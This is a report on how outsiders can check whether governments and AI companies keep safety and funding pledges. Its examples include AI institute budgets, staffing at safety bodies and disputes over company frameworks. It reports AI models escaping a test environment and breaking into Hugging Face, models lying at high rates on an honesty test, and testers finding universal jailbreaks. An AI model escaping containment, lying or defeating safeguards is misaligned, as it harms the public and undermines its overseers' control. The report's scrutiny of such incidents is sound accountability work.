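Payment is the strongest evidence but takes the longest to appear. DSIT published its accounts for the year to 31 March 2026 in mid-July, so a payment from April 2025 could take 15 months to show up in them. British departments also publish monthly lists of payments above £25,000, which come out sooner but omit salaries and are hard to add up for a single programme.

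### The delivery ratio

A simple measure of progress is the delivery ratio:

delivery ratio = money paid to date ÷ money planned to date

Suppose a five-year programme with a budget of 50 million planned to spend 12 million by month 18 but has paid 4 million. Its delivery ratio is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. Dividing by the full budget would give 8%, which looks alarming only because most of the money is not due yet. An observer without the programme's schedule might assume even spending, expect 15 million by month 18, and calculate a ratio of 0.27. The programme's own schedule is better because it usually allows for a slow start.

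A low ratio often has an innocent explanation. A new body cannot pay salaries until it has recruited people, and a competition between suppliers can take most of a year. Suppliers usually invoice after doing the work. A month's delay to one large purchase, such as a supercomputer, can lower the ratio for the whole year. Some programmes also cost less than planned. A high ratio isn't always a good sign either, since a department with money left in March may pay early for things it doesn't yet need.

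Measuring the ratio again six months later helps to tell a slow start from a stall. Suppose the programme planned to spend another 6 million between months 18 and 24. If it pays 5 million, its ratio for those six months is 0.83 and its overall ratio rises to 0.50, so it is now spending at nearly the planned rate. If it pays only half a million, the ratio for the six months is 0.08 and the overall ratio falls to 0.25, and somebody should ask why so little is being spent.

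### What happened to climate pledges

The Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects that help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change, publishes unusually good data on these gaps, showing what each government has pledged, signed for and paid in each fundraising round. The first column below shows what governments had pledged before any cancellations, using figures from Thwaites (2024) for the 2014 and 2019 rounds and from Climate Funds Update's *Green Climate Fund* for the 2023 round. The last three columns come from the fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) and are as of 31 July 2026. "Paid" includes promissory notes, which are written promises to pay on demand.

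| Round | Pledged before cancellations ($bn) | Still listed as pledged ($bn) | Signed ($bn) | Paid ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10.3 | 9.32 | 9.31 | 9.31 |
| 2019 | 10.0 | 9.87 | 9.87 | 9.85 |
| 2023 | 13.6 | 10.50 | 10.01 | 5.52 |

In the first two rounds, governments paid practically everything that the fund lists as signed. The large losses, about $1 billion from the 2014 round and $3 billion from the 2023 round, are between the first two columns. Together they match the $4 billion in American pledges that President Trump cancelled, according to e-mc2.gr's *After US cuts cash, Green Climate Fund head urges others*. Because the fund removes cancelled pledges from its list, the 2014 round now looks 99.9% paid, but governments paid 90% of what they originally pledged.

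The 2023 round covers 2024 to 2027, and governments have so far paid 55% of what they signed for. Equal monthly payments would have totaled about $6.5 billion by the end of July 2026, so the delivery ratio is 0.85. Sweden has paid in full, Germany and Japan have paid half, and Italy has paid none of its €300 million. Italy paid €280 million of the €300 million it promised in the previous round, so it is probably late again rather than defaulting.

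Signing has also been slow. The fund aims to turn every pledge into a signed agreement within a year. Nearly three years after the 2023 pledging conference, France and Canada had still not signed agreements for a combined $489 million.

Signed pledges to the fund looked almost certain to be paid until 12 May 2026, when Britain told the fund that it would halve its pledge from £1.6 billion to £0.8 billion, despite having signed an agreement for the full amount. GCFWatch's *Daily Updates* (2026), a record of the fund's board meeting by civil society groups, describes the announcement. The GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026) calls this the first time a contributor has failed to honour a signed agreement with the fund. This can't be checked against the fund's current table, which no longer shows the American money missing from the 2014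 round. About a tenth of the money governments signed for in the 2023 round is now unlikely to arrive.

The British cut also shows how a delivery ratio can mislead. The July table still lists Britain's full pledge of £1.62 billion, of which Britain has paid £655 million, or 40%. Once the fund records the cut, the same payments will amount to 81% of the reduced pledge, so observers should always divide by the original pledge.

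Averages across rounds can also hide a shortfall in one of them. *Climate Finance Thematic Briefing* (Watson, Schalatek and Evéquoz, 2026) lists $30.0 billion pledged and $23.8 billion deposited over all three rounds, or 79%. Two of those rounds were complete, but only about half the money for the other had arrived. A newer fund for countries that have suffered climate damage had received $446 million of the $817 million pledged, or 55%, according to Climate Funds Update (2026).

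These percentages do not apply directly to AI. Climate pledges send money abroad, and few of a government's own voters defend that spending, whereas an AI institute employs people at home. AI funding is more likely to follow the same pattern of losses, which are largest between announcement and signature and far smaller afterwards.

### Following the money to the UK AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million in start-up funding for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and it confirmed the funding to Parliament that September (Camrose 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). In November the technology secretary wrote to a House of Lords committee that the taskforce would become a more permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

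The promised funding has since grown. In its annual report and accounts, DSIT (2026) includes £240 million for the institute in its research budget for 2026-27 to 2029-30, an average of £60 million a year. This is planned spending, and the four-year period has only just begun.

Outsiders can't easily calculate a delivery ratio for the institute because the accounts don't list its spending separately. They break down DSIT's £15.5 billion of spending in 2025-26 under headings such as "science and research" (£2.5 billion) and "capability" (£269 million), and the institute's costs presumably fall under one or more of these headings. The accounts therefore don't show how much was spent on testing AI models.

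Contract notices provide some of the missing detail, and anyone can use them to check whether a supplier delivered. The institute runs the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the science by experts from many countries. In a notice published on 23 April 2025, DSIT explained that the institute needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write the next edition. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), the award notice, followed on 19 May and put the contract's value at £720,000. The supplier was Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, according to Stotles' *International Resource*.

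Another DSIT notice covers an outside review of the institute's methods for assessing risk, with bids of about £64,000. The sum is small, but an organisation that only wanted to look busy would have little reason to pay for criticism of its methods.

Together, the two contracts are worth about 1.3% of the institute's average annual budget from 2026. Procurement registers don't include salaries or grants, so even a full list of contracts would miss much of the institute's spending. For example, it awards grants through its £5 million Challenge Fund. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives a limit of £200,000 per project, so the fund would have to support at least 25 projects to spend all its money.

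Computing power is another large cost that the institute's budget may not show. The government launched Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, in July 2025 and has committed £1 billion to expand public AI computing capacity twentyfold. Universities and companies also want to use this capacity, so the institute's share of it would be a better signal than either figure, ideally measured in hours used rather than hours reserved.

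The best evidence that the institute is doing what the government promised comes from its work. DSIT reports that it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. These are the department's own statements, but developers could contradict them if they were false. The institute also had more than 30 technical researchers within about a year of the announcement and now has over 100 technical staff. Although the financial evidence is patchy, it is still fairly safe to conclude that the government is carrying out this commitment. If the testing stopped, however, the published accounts would be slow to show it.

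### What a tender reveals

In 2025 the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, invited bids for technical help with testing models. The tender was worth €9.08 million and had six lots, five of which deal with specific severe risks. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, and loss of control over AI, according to a copy of the notice (lrvalstybe.lt's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* links the tender to the articles of the AI Act that let the Commission monitor companies, evaluate models and order changes.

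Unlike a budget line for "AI safety", the tender specifies the work as well as the sum. AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, another copy of the notice, describes workshops where contractors and the AI Office would develop risk scenarios and thresholds, along with new testing tools that only the Commission would have. Asking for private tools shows some thought about how testing can go wrong, since a company that knows a test in advance can train its model to pass.

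The tender's date is also informative. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). That was about 11 months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, which left time to award contracts and build some tools before they were needed. If the tender had come out after August 2026, the Commission would have had powers it was not equipped to use.

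A tender is only an invitation to bid, so the Commission could receive no acceptable bids, cancel some lots or take so long that the specification goes out of date. An award notice is much stronger evidence, because it names a supplier that expects to be paid and can be asked about its work. The British contract with Mila had reached the award stage, so it is better evidence of delivery than the EU tender, even though the tender is worth about ten times as much and is more closely connected to testing models.

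Neither kind of notice can show whether officials use what they buy. Contractors could deliver every workshop and tool on time, and the Commission could still decide not to confront a company whose model failed. Similarly, the £64,000 review of the British institute's methods matters only if the institute changed something as a result. Evidence of use would be a later decision that draws on the product, such as a published evaluation that relies on a threshold from one of the workshops. Purchase records can also expose false declarations, but only if someone compares them with what the buyer claimed.

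### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Companies have also made spending promises, and the best-known one concerned computing power. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. "Compute" means computing power, mainly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

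In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to products.

Within days, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about six people familiar with the team said OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20%. The team received a much smaller amount in the company's quarterly allocation, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. The shortage held back its more ambitious research, although the team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Five of the sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it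 had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had lost an internal argument about resources. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, and OODA Loop relays a separate report that the company often denied the team even a fraction of the promised computing power. The team therefore very likely received far less computing power than it expected.

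It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. In a letter that summer, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators asked the company how it would honour the pledge or, if it would not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research. OpenAI replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, rather than one team, and that it was still upholding it (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman repeated the point online the next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced.

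The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. It called Superalignment the company's main research bet but added that "many teams" would contribute. But it reserved the computing power for controlling superintelligent AI, and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. In 2024, Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". This broader purpose is easier to satisfy, so OpenAI had in effect rewritten the commitment while describing it as unchanged.

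### Why outsiders can't check a computing pledge

OpenAI's pledge had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect equal amounts of computing power each year or very little until the fourth. Suppose that after ten months the team had used 1% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Under an even schedule of 5% a year, it should have received 4.2% by then, so the delivery ratio would be 0.24, a serious shortfall. Under a schedule of 1% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, it should have received only 0.8%, so the ratio would be 1.2, slightly ahead of plan. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it always planned to provide most of the computing power near the end.

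Outsiders also do not know how much computing power OpenAI had secured in July 2023, and "secured" could include chips that it had ordered but not received. The pledge was for a share of that fixed amount, and AI companies have expanded quickly, so it was probably smaller than many people imagined when they heard "20%". If OpenAI had secured 100 units, it promised 20, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If it used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, those five units would fall from 10% of its computing in the first year to just over 1% in the fourth.

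It also matters what counts as safety work. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company that counted all such training could reach 20% without doing any research on superintelligence.

A newer figure could cause the same confusion. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that its expanded safety monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. If the monitoring adds 20 units to every 100, it accounts for 20 ÷ 120, or 17%, of the computing used for the monitored work, and a smaller share of the company's total if some work is not monitored. This is a substantial expense and shows that OpenAI is now paying for a safeguard. But monitoring models for bad behaviour is different from researching how to control superintelligent ones, so it might count towards the pledge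 as Altman worded it in 2024, but hardly towards the original.

A pledge that outsiders could check would state a number of chip-hours, a date for each instalment and the kinds of work that qualify. Someone with access to the company's records would also need to do the counting. OpenAI began admitting such people in November 2026, when four outside organisations started assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* summarises their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to safety research is not among them, but adding it would be a modest change. An assessor could publish only that percentage, which is what the senators asked for in 2024, and the company could keep its total capacity secret.

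## Staff and their authority

OpenAI's Superalignment team had well-known leaders, but they could not make managers hand over the promised computing power, so anyone who judged the promise by the team's talent would have been too optimistic. An observer should check separately whether a named person is responsible for the commitment, whether the organization has filled the posts it planned, whether the people in those posts have the right skills, and whether any of them can delay or stop a decision.

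| Signal | What outsiders can see | How a promiser can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Named person responsible | Usually visible, in an organisation chart or a published policy | Add a title to someone who keeps their old job and gets no staff |
| Posts filled against posts planned | Often visible for governments, rarely for companies | Retitle existing staff, advertise posts and leave them empty, or lower the plan |
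| Relevant skill | Partly visible, in job titles, research papers and the flaws that staff find | Hire famous researchers and give them other work |
| Power to delay or stop a decision | Written rules are sometimes public, but outsiders seldom learn how leaders apply them | Create a committee whose advice leaders may ignore |

Appointing someone to oversee a safety commitment is easy, so it is weak evidence that the commitment is being carried out, though it does give outsiders a person to question. Anthropic's safety framework includes the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, which the company gave to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, in October 2024. A founder has the standing to hold back a model but also has a large financial interest in selling it.

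Filling posts is harder to fake than announcing them because the organization has to pay salaries every month. A simple measure is the fill rate, the number of people in post divided by the number planned. The rate rises when the organization hires, but also when it cuts the planned number, so observers should keep dividing by the first published target.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission has changed its staffing plans for the AI Office several times. In February 2024 it expected to need about 100 people, 20 of them transferred from elsewhere in the Commission, as Euronews reported. By late May it planned for the office to start work on 16 June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

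The office took about two years to reach that number. Around the end of 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, a fill rate of 61%. Euronews put the total at 100 in May 2025. By that autumn it was above 125, with another 35 planned by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the figure of more than 140 in a reply to Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in June 2026 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That meets the 2024 target but may be only 88% of the roughly 160 planned for the end of 2025.

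The office grew by about three people a month, which suggests that the commitment is progressing slowly but has not stalled. Transformer gives mostly practical reasons for the pace: hiring takes months, staff generally have to be EU citizens, and recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, far less than AI companies pay.

The total also overstates how many people supervise AI models. The office's six units include robotics, health and "AI for societal good", according to *The European AI Office* on data.europa.eu. Voss found that only about 30 of the 85 staff were working on the AI Act, and called for more than 200. By June 2026 the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. The British institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, already had about 90 technical staff in August 2025.

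The office hired too late for its first duties but mostly in time for its first enforcement work. When the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, it had no safety unit head and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December. The Commission could not enforce those rules for another year, and by then it had a sizeable safety unit. Despite the earlier vacancies, the Commission sent its first large round of information requests within a month of gaining enforcement powers.

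The next test of the office's staffing is a Commission proposal from late 2025 to give it more AI systems to supervise. In the proposal's staffing statement, available from the Council of the EU, the Commission estimates that the new tasks need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 redeployed from existing work and 38 additional. If the office later reports 53 people on these tasks but its total has barely grown, the Commission will have retitled existing staff instead of adding the 38.

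### The US centre

The American counterpart is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In February 2025 NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as gutted. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a less dramatic picture of its AI programme, with 81 posts and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff (83%) in 2025, and 93 posts and 82 full-time equivalents in 2026.

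Those numbers cover all of NIST's AI work, and the submission has no separate headcount for the centre. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total and that the centre has about $15 million. If the centre spent all of that on technical staff, it could employ about 43 people.

For the financial year that began on 1 October 2026, NIST asked Congress to fund 34 more posts at the centre, which it listed by job title and grade. They include five scientists to evaluate models and two specialists in offensive hacking, and only five are for managers or support staff. NIST budgeted for 25 full-time equivalents because it expected some posts to be vacant for part of the year. A list like this is better evidence than a round number because someone had to work out what each person would do.

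But on 30 September, the day before the financial year began, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the centre's teams as "not hiring at this time". This may simply be because NIST cannot fill posts before Congress funds them. NIST had earlier advertised a testing job under a special authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, so it has sometimes tried to recruit quickly. If Congress provides the money and the notices stay up for several months, the 34 posts will begin to look as if they exist only on paper.

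The centre started testing with a small staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre has tested frontier models since the Biden administration and that its technical staff is widely regarded as among the best in Washington. A low headcount is therefore weak evidence that no work is under way. There is less evidence of what the tests found. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre.

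The US centre has skilled testers but little power to act on their findings. Companies take part in its tests voluntarily, and no law obliges them or other agencies to follow its advice. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw it, but that the results had little influence on the decision. The EU, by contrast, gave its office legal powers before the office had enough staff.

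In April 2026 the White House also removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over on an acting basis (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head. The post is formally filled, but an acting director who also runs the parent agency has less time for it.

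In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. This undercuts NIST's budget request, which measures the benefit of the new posts by the number of published test reports. NIST expects to publish eight in 2027 with the extra staff and four without. The halt was partial, because NIST still lists an item on a Chinese model released that August.

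By October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and money. Both could happen. If test results began to change decisions about releases, that would be a good sign. It would be worrying if the centre stopped publishing findings that embarrass American companies. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would make the centre harder to sideline but would not by itself give it a veto.

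### Who can stop a release

Companies' decision rules are even harder to examine, because outsiders see only what the companies publish or tell assessors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) criticises three of the largest American developers on this point.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and advises on whether they are adequate. The index urges the company to remove its leaders' ability to override the group. OpenAI openly states in the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that the group advises and the leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI also announced in September 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a release until the committee's safety concerns had been addressed, so on paper someone other than the chief executive can stop a launch.

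A company has reasonable grounds for letting its leaders overrule an advisory group, since the group may be mistaken and does not answer to shareholders or courts. But if leaders can do so in private, outsiders can learn little from the group's existence about what happens when safety and revenue conflict. OpenAI could keep the override and tell outsiders much more by publishing how often its leaders had used it, even without naming the models.

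The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt deployment independently of executives. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind assigned the review of response plans to "appropriate" governance bodies and gave three councils as examples. The company may have a settled procedure that its staff understand, but outsiders cannot tell whether one council's objection is enough to block a plan, or whether a team could take the plan to another council more likely to approve it.

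The index is harsher on xAI. It reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that connects a breached risk threshold to a decision about deployment. In its 2025 framework, xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Naming owners would meet the test of responsibility, but not the tests of staff or power. However, unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, xAI did not return the index's survey, which partly explains the missing evidence. A company with a capable team could easily correct this impression by publishing the team's size, who leads it, and which decisions that person can block.

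A company's written decision rule is more reliable when it gives the safety group little authority than when it gives the group a lot. The company has no obvious reason to lie about the group being only advisory, but if the rule grants a veto, an observer still needs to know who appoints the members, whether they can lose their jobs for using it, and whether they see the test results early enough to affect the decision.

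### Departures and closed teams

People who leave safety teams sometimes reveal things that are not in the company's documents, but resignations are also routine. If 15% of a 25-person safety team leave in an ordinary year, the chance that at least one person leaves in any six months is 1 − 0.85^12.5, or 87%. Even if someone always resigned in the six months before a commitment was weakened, a resignation would be only 1.15 times as likely then as in an ordinary six months (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.87).

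The table compares some prominent departures with later changes at the same company.

| Departure | Reason given in public | Later change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI, which closes their team | Leike said safety had come second to products | Summer 2024: OpenAI describes its computing pledge as covering safety work across the company | About three months |
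| August 2024: John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic | He wanted to focus on alignment research, and did not blame OpenAI | April 2025: OpenAI's framework allows looser safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Eight months |
| October 2024: Miles Brundage leaves OpenAI, which closes his AGI Readiness team | He wanted more freedom to publish | The same April 2025 change | Six months |
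| November 2024: Lilian Weng, head of safety systems, leaves OpenAI | She wanted to try something new after almost seven years | The same April 2025 change | Five months |
| February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, leaves Anthropic | He wrote of the difficulty of letting values govern actions | February 2026: Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | About two weeks |

The departures came before the changes in every row, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks. Three rows share the same later change, so they cannot count as three confirmations. Companies also revise their frameworks often. Anthropic has published a new version roughly every four months, so a revision would soon follow almost any resignation there.

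Schulman and Weng gave ordinary explanations for leaving, and there is no strong reason to reject them. Sharma's case is more suggestive, because a major policy change takes longer than two weeks to prepare and insiders could have known about it. But his letter was general and does not establish that he left because of the new policy.

Commitments can also weaken without a high-profile resignation. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, but no safety departure from Google DeepMind or Meta drew as much attention as Leike's. A lack of public criticism is little reassurance when former employees risk a legal dispute for speaking, and the index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The director of the US centre resigned in July, a month after the administration halted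 publication, so the resignation gave no advance warning of the halt.

Many people who leave one safety body simply take their expertise to another. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. The EU AI Office recruited one researcher from Google and another from the British institute, and at least two of its staff went to the British institute in 2025. The three safety researchers who left OpenAI in October 2026 are a separate case, because the company dismissed them and the two sides disagree about why.

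People mostly remember dramatic exits because staff who leave angry write public letters, and journalists recall those letters when the company later breaks a promise. Few people remember a researcher who left to start a company if no scandal followed. Searching backwards from a broken promise adds to this bias, since there is nearly always an earlier resignation to find.

A departure is more informative if it is one of many, if the post stays empty, or if the company closes the team without reassigning its work. If 12 members of a 25-person team left within six months, ordinary turnover would be very unlikely to explain it, but an innocent reorganisation might. A departure is also more informative if the person leaving makes a claim that others can check, or gives something up to make it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company,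 even though he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. His refusal is good evidence that his concern was sincere, but not that he was right about the company.

A fairer test would start with a full list of safety staff, such as the contributors named in a company's system cards, and compare their departure rate over the next year with that of the company's other researchers. If both groups lost a fifth of their members, the cause would more likely be the job market than a retreat from safety.

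## What companies do when a commitment is costly

A company can hire safety staff and publish a framework without losing a sale. Following the framework becomes expensive when a model is ready to sell and the rules require another month of work. By then the company has paid for training, customers are waiting, and a competitor may be about to release something better. A company that wrote its framework for show behaves much like one that intends to follow it until a release, when the two should start to differ.

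The American fines are too small to outweigh the revenue a company can lose by delaying. If a two-week delay reduces revenue by 5% during those weeks, a company that earns $20 billion a year loses about $38 million, or 38 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. A company that waits anyway gives outsiders good evidence that it takes its framework seriously.

Most releases don't show whether a company will keep a difficult commitment, because the model is well below every threshold and the framework requires nothing unusual. Even twenty smooth releases of harmless models are weak evidence of how the company would handle a dangerous one.

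### What to look for at a release

| Step | What outsiders can look for | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated | A limit in the framework, set before the model existed | The wording is loose enough to reinterpret |
| Test run | The name of the test and the exact model tested | The company relies on tests of an older model |
| Result published | A score that readers can compare with the limit | The company publishes only its conclusion |
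| Safeguard applied or release held | A description of the safeguard and how well it worked, or a delay | The company adds safeguards against a different risk |
| System card on the day | A card dated the day users get access | The card comes later or not at all |

The fourth step is the hardest to judge because it seldom has a pass mark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that outside testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the safeguards, using earlier versions of the model. They found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that consistently defeat a safeguard. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided these findings should not block the release because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps. Its framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so nobody outside the company can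 prove that decision right or wrong. Disputes about releases therefore tend to be about the other steps.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

The table of required safeguards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that models with High cybersecurity ability need safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the system card, however, OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which was not adequate for the safety report that the framework describes. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim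 it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53.

OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous", promised to clarify it in a later version, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

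The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the same row of the table. A separate table also calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any area, which would be partly redundant if High cybersecurity ability were enough by itself. But "in conjunction with" appears in the column describing the risk, and most readers would look for the requirements in the column listing the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

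OpenAI's factual claim is weaker than its reading of the rule. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. According to the same system card, the American testing centre saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The centre's experts may have been guiding that work, so it does not prove that the model could act alone. But OpenAI had assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability because it could not rule that out, and could have done the same for autonomy.

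Nobody with authority has publicly settled the dispute. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument returned in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that the models had reportedly operated independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer say they lacked long-range autonomy. Several experts also thought the models had reached the next level, "Critical", at which the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for argument, because a Critical model must find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's questions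 about the level. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High.

In the February dispute, critics said that OpenAI lacked safeguards for models inside the company. Five months later, models escaped from an internal test. OpenAI has since said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, which implies that the internal test had weaker protection. An internal test may not count as "large-scale internal deployment", and the safeguards that critics wanted might have failed too. But this is one of the few cases where a visible gap in compliance preceded the kind of incident the missing safeguard was meant to prevent.

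### Google's Deep Think and xAI's limit on dishonesty

Gallagher describes two more disputes in an account for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against the conduct at issue. The facts and the companies' replies below come from that account.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Asked whether it had published any, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch.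 A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that people had therefore used a frontier model for seven days with no published evaluation.

That inference is plausible but unproven. The comparison is with the ordinary model, not the previous Deep Think, so some of the higher score could come from the extra thinking time. Google's first reply is weak even if true, because the framework refers to an increase in performance, whatever causes it. Its second reply is better, because if Google ran new evaluations before the launch, it did what the quoted wording requires and failed only to show anyone the results. But a company that had run no evaluations could have sent the same reply.

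xAI had set itself a much clearer limit. Its full framework, published in August 2025, about six months after the Seoul deadline, ruled out deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company explained that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. There is some sense in this, since a test of honesty in conversation may be a poor guide to how a coding tool behaves. Gallagher answers that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk with models that act on a user's behalf. xAI could have written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier.

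A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. A score this close to the limit provides little reassurance. If the test had 1,000 questions, the standard error near 50% would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. A model with a true rate of 51% would then pass about a quarter of the time. A company that could retest with new questions would pass more often. Outsiders need to know how many times the company ran the test, as well as the score it published.

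OpenAI, Google and xAI each disputed what their own rules covered, and none is reported to have denied the basic facts. Any rule has borderline cases, so a narrow reading does not prove bad faith. Such a reading is more believable if the company published it before having a model that depended on it. OpenAI said it had only "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and Google explained its reading after outsiders asked.

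xAI's breach is the easiest to see because its limit was a number. A count of proven breaches would therefore favour companies with vaguer frameworks, much as the G7 scores favour vaguer commitments.

### Anthropic's policy without a pause

A company that expects to break a promise can change it first. This is more honest than quietly breaking it, but the public loses the same protection.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out levels of ability and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original text stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause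 dangerous AI development*.

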